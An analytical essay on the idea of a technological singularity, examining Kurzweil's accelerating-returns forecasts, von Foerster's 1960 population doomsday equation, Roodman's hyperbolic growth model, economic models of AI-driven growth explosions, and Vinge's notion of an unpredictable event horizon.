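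*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tests the assumption of steadily accelerating progress by applying it to the past. If progress doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as the whole period from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. The post concludes that this "just can't be right" on any reasonable definition of human progress. The same formula gives the nineteenth century, which produced the railway, the telegraph and the electric light, only about five days of progress at the pace of 2000.

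Kurzweil believes that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so he could reply that earlier doublings took longer and that earlier centuries therefore account for more progress. But he would need to say how long those doublings took, and if the acceleration is accelerating, the 20,000 years would be an underestimate for the present century. A more serious problem is that his account gives no unit for "progress". Knowledge, health and the way people live need not change at the same pace as the number of calculations that a dollar buys, which may well double every year or two.

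In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, and then "do the same again in only seven years". The historian Michael Bess continues the sequence in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, and says that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each interval were half the last, infinitely many of them would fit into 28 years. If the pace instead doubles every decade, successive 20-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals do not halve each time, and their total has no limit. Bess's objection therefore applies to the halving that Kurzweil's wording suggests, but not to the exponential growth it was meant to illustrate.

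### The missing special point

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He also describes it as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where technology "appears to be growing at infinite speed". He grants that the rates remain finite and the mathematics contains no rupture.

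An exponential curve has no natural turning point because its growth time never changes. Growth time is a quantity divided by its rate of increase, which is how long the quantity would take to double if it kept increasing by the same amount each year. A city of a million people that gains 50,000 a year has a growth time of 20 years. In exponential growth, the rate of increase rises in proportion to the quantity, so the ratio stays constant. For anything that doubles every decade, the growth time is 14.4 years, whether calculated in 1950, 2000 or 2045.

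Kurzweil nevertheless writes in *Reinventing humanity* that growth becomes explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), replies that exponential curves have no knees. The bend seems to lie near the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever the graph ends. If we define the knee as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height, a quantity that doubles every decade always reaches it 33 years before the graph ends. The knee is in 1967 on a graph that ends in 2000, and in 2067 on one that ends in 2100. Someone who plots the data up to the present will therefore always find that the explosion began recently.

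Double exponential growth has no special point either. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, the doubling time of computing power per dollar falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045. It shortens smoothly, and 2045 looks much like the years on either side.

The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in The Technium, his online book in progress, arguing that take-off will always seem to be "just about now". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10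 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater.

This is a good reply, because equal percentage changes can have very unequal effects on people. But the growth curve alone doesn't show at what level the internet would become transformative, because that depended on how many people there are and how many of their friends, shops and employers were already connected. To date a singularity this way, Kurzweil has to name the level and explain why it matters.

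### The threshold behind 2045

Kurzweil did name a level of computer hardware in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about as many, assuming 10¹⁶ per brain and about ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045 because he says the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough.

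AI Impacts questions why a billion is the right multiple. If each year's new machines were as capable as the whole of humanity, they would presumably already disrupt human life. A billionfold excess makes some sense as an upper limit, since something drastic should surely have happened by then, but this only implies that the singularity should come by 2045 and gives no reason to expect it in 2045 rather than 2033.

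Kurzweil usually replies that such choices matter little because, with exponential growth, even a large error in an estimate shifts the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on how fast computing improves. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings. To fit them between about 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months, but the curve in Kurzweil's 2001 essay has it doubling about every nine months in that period. If it doubled once a year, it would reach the billionfold level in the early 2060s. With his higher estimates for the early 2030s, the required increase would be smaller, but still about a millionfold.

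The threshold also measures capacity, which is only indirectly related to the speed of change in human life. Kurzweil says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that the software of intelligence is more critical. He expected researchers to get that software by studying the brain with scanners whose resolution doubled every year. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this progress with progress in hardware in measurable terms, so his argument doesn't show the software will be ready on time.

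The publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's date of 2045 but seems to describe a different event. In this description, AI surpasses human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and becomes superintelligent in the 2030s. By 2045 people connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent, and "This is the Singularity." Superintelligent machines might therefore exist for ten years before the singularity, which would be very odd under Vinge's definition. The date also depends on brain implants, and a forecast of the price of computing can't be used to predict when surgeons, patients and regulators will be ready for them.

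A timescale definition would give Kurzweil a threshold more closely connected to human life. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles every decade, as he says, and that the singularity occurs when progress that would take a century at the pace of 2000 happens within a chosen human reference time. Because the amount of change is fixed rather than a percentage, exponential growth does cross this threshold. The table gives the crossing dates, allowing for the pace to keep rising during each period.

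| Human reference time | First year in which a period of this length brings 100 years of progress |
|---|---|
| Lifetime (80 years) | 1948 |
| Generation (25 years) | 2006 |
| Electoral term (4 years) | 2044 |
| Annual budget (1 year) | 2066 |
| One month | 2102 |

By this measure, a person born in 1948 who lived for 80 years would see a century of progress, and a government elected in 2044 would see as much in a single term. Using an electoral term as the timescale happens to give almost exactly Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but he doesn't argue for the date on these grounds, and the curve continues smoothly through 2044.

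### Milestones from the past

Kurzweil also argues from the timing of major events, which he calls paradigm shifts. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, the main changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* developed in hundreds of thousands. Early human technologies such as fire and sharp edges took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

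His chart of such events, "Countdown to Singularity", plots how long ago each event happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The events lie close to a straight line that runs down toward the present. Kelly objected that any graph of this kind will put a singularity at time zero, which is now. In the Veneer Magazine version of his essay, he reports that the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about 30 years before the present, and found that the singularity was already due.

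Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can extrapolate a straight line when the time axis is logarithmic. He said the chart's only point was to show that paradigm shifts have accelerated. He seems right about the extrapolation, but his answer means the chart doesn't support 2045 or any other date for the singularity.

Kelly's objection is also a little too strong. If major events had always come a thousand years apart, the same axes would show a flat line, so the downward slope does contain some information. But a biased list would produce the same slope. People know much more about recent events than about remote ones, and they divide the recent past more finely. A list might give the telephone, the computer and the internet separate entries but count the whole development of stone tools as one. If a list includes fewer events per century the further back it goes,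 the intervals will shrink toward the date it was made even if the rate of change is constant, so a historian who made such a list in 1900 might have found a singularity in 1900.

Theodore Modis, who works on technological forecasting, tried to reduce this problem by pooling thirteen sets of milestones from various scientific sources, covering the period from the big bang to the present (Modis 2002, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*). *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that he treated every milestone as equally important and calculated the complexity each one added by dividing that importance by the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a gap of 500 years therefore counts as adding twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 1,000 years.

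Modis fitted two curves to the results. In an exponential, the jumps in complexity keep growing forever, whereas in a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, they reach a maximum and then shrink. He preferred the logistic because it fitted better and agreed with common sense. That curve implied that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate in 2002 and that change would soon slow.

Two decades later, Modis compared the forecasts with what had happened. The exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he could identify none. The logistic curve put the next one at about 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. However, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treats AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable in importance to the internet. Using 14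 milestones since people first controlled fire, he expects the next in about 2050 to 2052.

The exponential forecast gave dates that have now passed, so its failure is modest evidence against steady acceleration. But if AI counts as a milestone of the early 2020s, the logistic curve was wrong too, by about ten years. Both tests depend on Modis's judgement of which milestones are important enough to include. Someone who included smartphones or gene editing could defend at least part of the exponential forecast.

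Pooling the lists also can't remove a bias they share. If all thirteen divide recent history more finely, so will their average. The assumption that every milestone is equally important matters even more, because it makes "complexity" measure only how close together the milestones are in time. Crowded milestones will then show rising complexity whatever they are. If the internet mattered less than the origin of agriculture, some of the acceleration would disappear.

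### Whether the whole process levels off

Modis and Kurzweil agree that individual technologies follow S-curves, but disagree about whether their sum also levels off. Kurzweil himself mentions the usual comparison with rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until food and space run out. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two relatively unbounded resources. One is its own growing order, since each stage supplies better tools for the next. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which keeps providing new options, through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, but calculates that this limit will not constrain progress before the twenty-second century.

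New technologies do replace old ones, as the five kinds of computing hardware show, but this does not guarantee exponential growth. If every new technology added the same amount as the last, in the same time, the total would rise in a roughly straight line. Growth is exponential only if each technology multiplies the total by a similar factor and arrives before the previous one has been flat for long. Computing met this condition for a century. Kurzweil's law is the claim that technology in general will keep meeting it, which his examples alone cannot establish. Past growth does not settle the matter either way, because an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential in its early stages. At one per cent of its final height, a logistic curve is growing only one per cent more slowly than the exponential it resembles.

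Kurzweil's law is even less secure when applied to the whole universe. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces the growth of order back to the first chemical structures after the big bang. But Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the big bang. If these preliminary results are correct, not every evolutionary process accelerates, and one would need a separate reason to expect human technology to keep accelerating.

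The physicist Eric Chaisson uses energy flow instead of lists of milestones. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) proposes measuring a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. For human societies, this rises from about 40,000 ergs per second per gram among hunter-gatherers to 100,000 among early farmers, 300,000 in industrial societies and 500,000 for the average person today. The figure has risen faster for machines, from about a million for the first aeroplanes to about a hundred million for modern military jets.

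Chaisson concludes that cultural change is accelerating rapidly, and that people and machines together show faster than exponential growth. Yet he finds "no evidence for an event of singular import or uniqueness". In his view, a technological singularity would be no more fundamental than the origin of life or of language. He also sees signs that the curves for engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole are beginning to flatten.

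His data support the acceleration less firmly than he suggests. He describes the straight lines on his graph as exponential growth, but both axes are logarithmic, so the lines represent power laws. His estimates for early societies are also rough. The conclusion that nothing in the record marks a unique event does not depend on the exact shape of the curve, and it is consistent with the mathematics of exponential growth.

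Energy flow may still be the wrong measure for detecting the event Kurzweil has in mind. By Chaisson's figures, a laptop has only about four times the energy density of ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, and slightly less than the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. He warns that the measure concerns complexity and not necessarily intelligence. A machine could become far more intelligent without using more energy per gram, and the change would not appear on his graph.

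## Can growth run to infinity at a finite date?

The equation for hyperbolic growth reaches an infinite value after a finite time, so it gives a date for a singularity without the added threshold that exponential growth needs. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic equations to world population and economic output, and have written similar ones for AI. The predicted dates include 2026, 2030 and 2047.

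### Where the date comes from

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to the equation

dx/dt = a x^(1+b)

where t is time and a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a x^b. If b were zero, this rate would be constant and the growth exponential. When b is 1, doubling x doubles the percentage rate, as in the hyperbolic columns of the earlier table of doublings. When b is 0.5, x has to quadruple before the rate doubles.

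To solve the equation, put x on one side and time on the other, which gives x^(−1−b) dx = a dt. Integrating both sides gives x^(−b) = ab(T − t), where T is a constant that depends on the starting size. It follows that

x = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and x grows without limit, so T is the date of the finite-time singularity. A smaller starting size or a smaller value of a makes T later, but T remains finite.

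The growth time, x divided by dx/dt, equals b(T − t), so it falls linearly to zero at T. With b = 1, it equals the time remaining. For other values of b, dividing the growth time by b gives the time remaining. A quantity that grows at 2.5 per cent a year has a growth time of 40 years, so its curve becomes infinite in 40 years if b is 1 and in 80 years if b is 0.5.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so any real process must leave the curve before T. A timescale definition does not require infinity. If it requires the growth time to fall below a human reference time of R years, the curve crosses that threshold R/b years before T. With b = 1, growth time drops below a 25-year generation 25 years before T, and below a four-year electoral term four years before T. Whether a real process meets the definition therefore depends on how long it stays on the curve. If it leaves 50 years before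 T, growth time never gets as short as a generation. If it leaves in the last year, growth time has already been shorter than an electoral term for at least three years.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit this equation to the real world is a paper published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

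Most animal populations level off because crowding increases competition, as fruit flies do in a bottle. The three researchers suggested that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and might therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

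N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until doomsday. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01, so the growth time almost equals the time remaining. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years on either side. The data could not justify naming a day. Von Foerster picked 13 November partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Even the 5.5-year margin holds only if the curve has the right shape and the exponent is close to 1. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

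The article's most famous line was that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". On the fitted curve, this would happen only shortly before the population becomes infinite. One year before that date, the population is 179 billion, and there is still at least a square metre of land per person until about eleven hours before it.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention for a real problem. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern, describes von Foerster as a trained magician who never broke character. Von Foerster's archive shows that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter he took for criticism,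 then had to revise it hurriedly when *Science* told him the letter was a joke.

In other, serious letters, mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The three researchers defended their mathematics and titled a 1962 reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction helps their case, because a projection is only a calculation of what would follow if a trend continued, while a forecast includes the claim that it will continue. Many readers ignored the difference, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

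The curve's predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled an article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The two claims differ by about a year, well within the error of the population estimates.

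The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts its peak at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates it to the early 1960s in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). On von Foerster's curve, the rate in 1968 should have been only 1.7 per cent, so population was then growing faster than the equation required. Population got ahead of the curve, which took about 25 years to catch up. Anyone who compared only the number of people with the curve would therefore have thought doomsday was on schedule long after the falling growth rate had signalled that the equation had failed.

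By November 2022, four years before the date, the curve had reached about 45 billion people, while the actual population had just passed eight billion. The UN now projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, as the Hungarian news site Origo reports in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the forecast misunderstood why population had grown. Better nutrition and sanitation had kept more children alive, rather than families having many more of them, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survived, parents had fewer of them, and contraception, education and the move to cities reduced births further. A larger population therefore did not keep producing faster growth. Cohen says that von Foerster described the pattern of growth correctly just as it stopped holding.

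Spears also says there was never any reason to expect such growth to continue, which seems too harsh. The growth rate had been rising for most of two thousand years, and contemporary demographers' forecasts for the following decades were often less accurate than this one. But the forecast depended on birth rates keeping their old relation to prosperity, and the long record of growth was not evidence that they would.

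The day passed quietly. Researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace, where they debated whether predicting a catastrophe helps to prevent it. Several retrospectives, including UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), describe the model as exponential, but exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, so it could not have produced a doomsday.

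Population never crossed the shorter timescale thresholds. When its growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year, its growth time was 48 years, shorter than a lifetime but nearly twice a generation. Had population followed the curve, growth time would have dropped below 25 years in about 2002. By 2020 the growth rate had halved, so the growth time was about 95 years, longer than most lifetimes. A society can therefore cross a timescale threshold and later cross back, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the singularity is irreversible.

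### From people to output

For most of history, more people meant more inventions, and inventions made it possible to feed more people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, thinks this feedback, which drove the old trend, stopped because population growth began to slow around 1960, and with it the supply of new researchers. He suggests that AI might restore the feedback by turning money into researchers directly.

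Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied economic output instead of population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His main series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It begins at $1.6 billion a year, based on 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at about $74 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are mostly informed guesses about population.

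He gives a simple example of why output might grow ever faster. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, because an idea can be used everywhere at once, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, people add 4 units to each input in the next generation, which triples them from 2 to 6. Output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. It therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, although people invest the same share of it in both.

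Standard growth models avoid reaching infinity at a finite date by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman thinks this makes them incomplete, since richer societies spend more on research. If technology depends on investment, as the other inputs to production do, steady growth becomes a special case and the normal outcome is explosive growth or decline.

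His curve has the same form as von Foerster's, with random shocks added. He borrowed the mathematics from financial economists' models for pricing options. In each small time step, output changes by an amount that depends on its current size, plus a random disturbance, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that affects everything later. When he ran the fitted model from 10,000 BC, one of twenty sample histories reached infinity by 3000 BC, and others had not done so by AD 5000. The median date for reaching infinity was 1527.

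If the model instead starts from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable, but he calculated the chance that it never arrives as about 1 in 10⁶⁹. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates b at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. He reposted it in May 2026, still dated June 2020 and with 2047 as the median.

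A probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ measures how firmly the conclusion follows from the model, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model is right. Roodman states that his ranges account for random shocks and errors in the estimated constants, but not for uncertainty about the model's structure. A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* complained that the result was no great mystery, because assuming that innovation grows with the size of the economy leads to an infinity by simple mathematics.

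The objection is partly fair. Roodman assumed an equation that can reach infinity at a finite date, but he estimated b from the data. An estimate eleven standard errors above zero is strong evidence that growth has been faster than exponential over the whole period. His assumption that one value of b applies to both Neolithic farmers and modern laboratories is more doubtful.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing the next observation with its predictions. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the histories he simulated from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the later fits included the earlier high figures. The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. He concludes that industrial growth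 broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

With b = 0.55 and an infinity in 2047, the simple curve without shocks has a growth time of 15.4 years in 2019, or growth of 6.5 per cent a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 per cent a year. The curve's growth rate rises to 8.7 per cent by 2026. Keeping Roodman's b but starting from the growth rate observed up to 2019 moves the infinity to about 2069. If growth stays at that rate, the projected date moves one year later each year.

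The model describes twelve thousand years well but does badly on the last few decades, the period with reliable data. Someone who prefers Hanson's growth modes can interpret the recent steady growth as normal for the industrial era. Roodman says that some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is permanent.

He interprets the infinity in 2047 as a sign of instability, in which the economy tends toward either explosion or decline, not as a forecast of infinite output. Real innovations take time to spread, and those delays alone would keep output finite. Natural resources might also run down. When the multi-input model included a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, output took off as before and then collapsed. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

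### When AI becomes the engineer

The economist Ihor Kendiukhov applies the same mathematics to AI alone in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time.

He writes A for the level of AI and I for the level of human intelligence. As long as people design AI, its growth follows dA/dt = kIA, where k is a constant. Human intelligence does not change, so this growth is exponential. Once A reaches I, machines replace the human engineers, so A replaces I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², which is the explosive equation with b = 1.

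As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and puts human intelligence 100 times ahead. On these assumptions, machines catch up in ten years. Their growth time at that moment is 2.16 years, and because b is 1, growth reaches infinity 2.16 years later. Counting from 2019, this gives a strong singularity around 2030. He calls the date a lower bound because the human lead is probably larger and equal computing power would not by itself mean equal intelligence. An error of a factor of ten in the human lead shifts the date by only five years, if processor performance is the right measure.

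Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence. If A exceeds every finite level, it exceeds whichever level a critic regards as decisive. But he accepts that physical limits rule out an infinite A, so the strong singularity cannot happen, even though it has an exact date in the model. The weak singularity is possible, but people would have to agree on a measure before they could date it. He treats the infinity as a stand-in for an abrupt change of regime, and admits that the growth curve cannot show what level of AI would cause one.

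Whether A reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how much better AI gets at engineering as it improves. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, then dA/dt = kA ln(A), and A grows double exponentially but stays finite at every date. If the growth rate is proportional to the square of the logarithm, A becomes infinite in finite time. Noisy data could easily hide the difference between the two equations. As A rises from a thousand to a million, the percentage growth rate doubles under the first and quadruples under the second.

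Random shocks can also affect whether and when growth explodes. Kendiukhov simulated a case in which, without shocks, AI would explode after 25 periods. With shocks, some runs exploded at about that time, some took far longer, and some had not exploded after 200 periods. In Roodman's model, shocks moved the date by thousands of years, although an explosion almost always came eventually. Kendiukhov also found that noise can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so a steady exponential record in computing is only weak evidence against a later explosion.

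Growth in a model can reach infinity at a finite date even if machines don't take over the engineering. In another of Kendiukhov's models, AI and economic output each grow at a rate proportional to their product, because a richer economy can spend more on AI and better AI makes the economy richer. If either stayed constant, the other would grow exponentially, but because both grow, they reach infinity in finite time.

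### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A simple economy shows how a type I explosion could happen. Suppose that machines do all the production, so that output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. If people invest a fixed share s of output in new machines and the machines do not wear out, K grows at a rate of sA. If technology also improves by 2 per cent a year for reasons outside the economy, the growth rate of K doubles every 35 years. From 5 per cent, it reaches 10 per cent after 35 years, 20 per cent after 70 and 40 per cent after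 105. This is double exponential growth, like Kurzweil's curve for computing.

Next suppose that machines do all the research as well. More machines produce more ideas, so dA/dt = K A^φ. The constant φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and it is negative if ideas get much harder to find. Machines still accumulate according to dK/dt = sAK. Dividing this by the equation for research gives dK/dA = sA^(1−φ), and integrating shows that K eventually rises in proportion to A^(2−φ). When we put this back into the research equation, φ cancels:

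dA/dt ≈ [s/(2 − φ)] A²

The result is a type II explosion with b = 1 for any φ below 2. Harder discoveries make the constant in the bracket smaller, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Duplicated research has the same effect. If doubling the machines less than doubles the useful research, so that K enters the research equation as K^λ with λ between 0 and 1, the bracket becomes λs/(2 − φ) and the A² remains.

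This result is surprisingly robust, so "ideas are getting harder to find" is a weaker objection than it first appears. But the result depends on machines doing every task in both production and research. If people remain necessary for some of the work, K no longer grows in proportion to output in this way, and the explosion may not occur.

The difference between the two types matters less for a timescale definition than it does mathematically. Growth time shrinks toward zero in both, so either would eventually cross any threshold based on growth time. The timing matters in practice, since a type I explosion with slowly improving technology could take a century to become noticeable.

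In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looks for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He treats the singularity as a sharp acceleration of growth and, as Kendiukhov points out, does not distinguish finite-time singularities from other kinds. For Nordhaus, the central issue is how easily information and computing can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour.

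One group of Nordhaus's tests concerns demand. If computing is to speed up growth across the whole economy, people should spend a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. He found no such general shift. His other tests concern production. If the hypothesis is right, capital should take a growing share of income, computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity should grow faster. The first two changes had occurred, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Even when he extended the favourable trends, the transition was many decades away, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

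His data predate the AI systems of the 2020s, so the conclusion is dated, but economists can repeat the tests as new figures arrive. The amount of warning the tests would give depends on the kind of explosion. With b = 1, growth is 3 per cent a year 33 years before it becomes infinite, 6 per cent 17 years before, and 12 per cent about eight years before, so statisticians would have a decade or two to notice the acceleration. If growth instead jumped because machines took over many jobs at once, earlier productivity figures might give no warning.

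### Growth of 30 per cent a year

Writers on AI and economics often ask about "explosive growth" rather than infinite growth. They usually mean growth in world output of at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the 3 per cent or less in standard extrapolations. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years and nearly triple in a four-year electoral term. The threshold is effectively a timescale definition of the singularity, with a growth time of just under four years.

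Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 per cent probability of such growth by 2043, four years before the model's median date for infinite output. Both dates have the same weakness, since they rely on growth returning to a trend that it has been below since 1990. But such growth is at least possible, and anyone with the national accounts could check whether it had happened.

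The main objection to explosive growth is that slow tasks would hold back fast ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones connect this to the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with little productivity growth absorb a rising share of spending. As machines make some goods almost free, growth comes to depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, such as drug trials.

Suppose every unit of output needs a fixed mix of tasks, and machines learn to do 90 per cent of the work instantly and at no cost. Everyone can then move to the remaining 10 per cent. Output rises tenfold and stops there, however intelligent the machines become. Under these assumptions, output cannot become infinite, and explosive growth cannot last.

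The usual reply is that a limited rise in output can still be very large, and that the limit may change. The table shows how much output could rise if people still had to do a given share of the original work, and the average growth rate if the whole gain came over ten or thirty years.

| Share of work left to people | Greatest possible rise in output | Annual growth if the rise takes 10 years | Annual growth if the rise takes 30 years |
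|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 17% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 5% | 20 times | 35% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

For growth to average 30 per cent a year over ten years, output must rise almost fourteenfold, so people could keep at most about 7 per cent of the work. If machines could later do that work too, perhaps with capable robots, growth could continue beyond the limit in the table.

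The reply supports a temporary burst of explosive growth better than a permanent one, and it depends on machines taking over nearly all work quickly. Even if people kept only 1 per cent of the work, growth would stay well below 30 per cent a year if firms took thirty years to install the machines.

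## Is the singularity the point beyond which we cannot predict?

On the event-horizon account, which comes mainly from Vinge, the singularity is a limit on what people can predict. Yudkowsky listed this account as one of his three schools of thought about the singularity. Such a limit is different from infinite growth, because a growth curve can become infinite at some date and still be predictable until then.

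Vinge argues that people have so far produced every new technology, so someone who understands human abilities and motives has at least a rough idea of what may come next. Once people create minds more intelligent than their own, those minds will do the inventing. People cannot foresee what such minds will think of, so models of the future that assume human inventors will fail. In the 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

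In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the singularity with the rise of human beings. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such trials much faster still, which would leave people as far behind as other animals are now. He wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

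### Stories nobody could write

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had met this limit first, because they try to describe in detail what technology will do. In the 1983 *Omni* piece, he wrote that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he described "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once placed their wildest ideas millions of years away, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

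Vinge had run into the problem himself. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling an attempt to write a story similar to one about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's novel *Across Realtime* avoids the problem. As the Long Now Foundation describes the plot, the characters are shut outside time in devices called "bobbles" while the rest of humanity disappears, and the mystery is what happened to everybody. The characters missed the event, so they know as little about it as the reader.

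This is weaker evidence than Vinge took it to be. A forecaster needs much less detail than a novelist, who has to portray particular people with motives and conversations. For example, the United Nations can project the world's population in 2084 without knowing what any individual will say or do that year.

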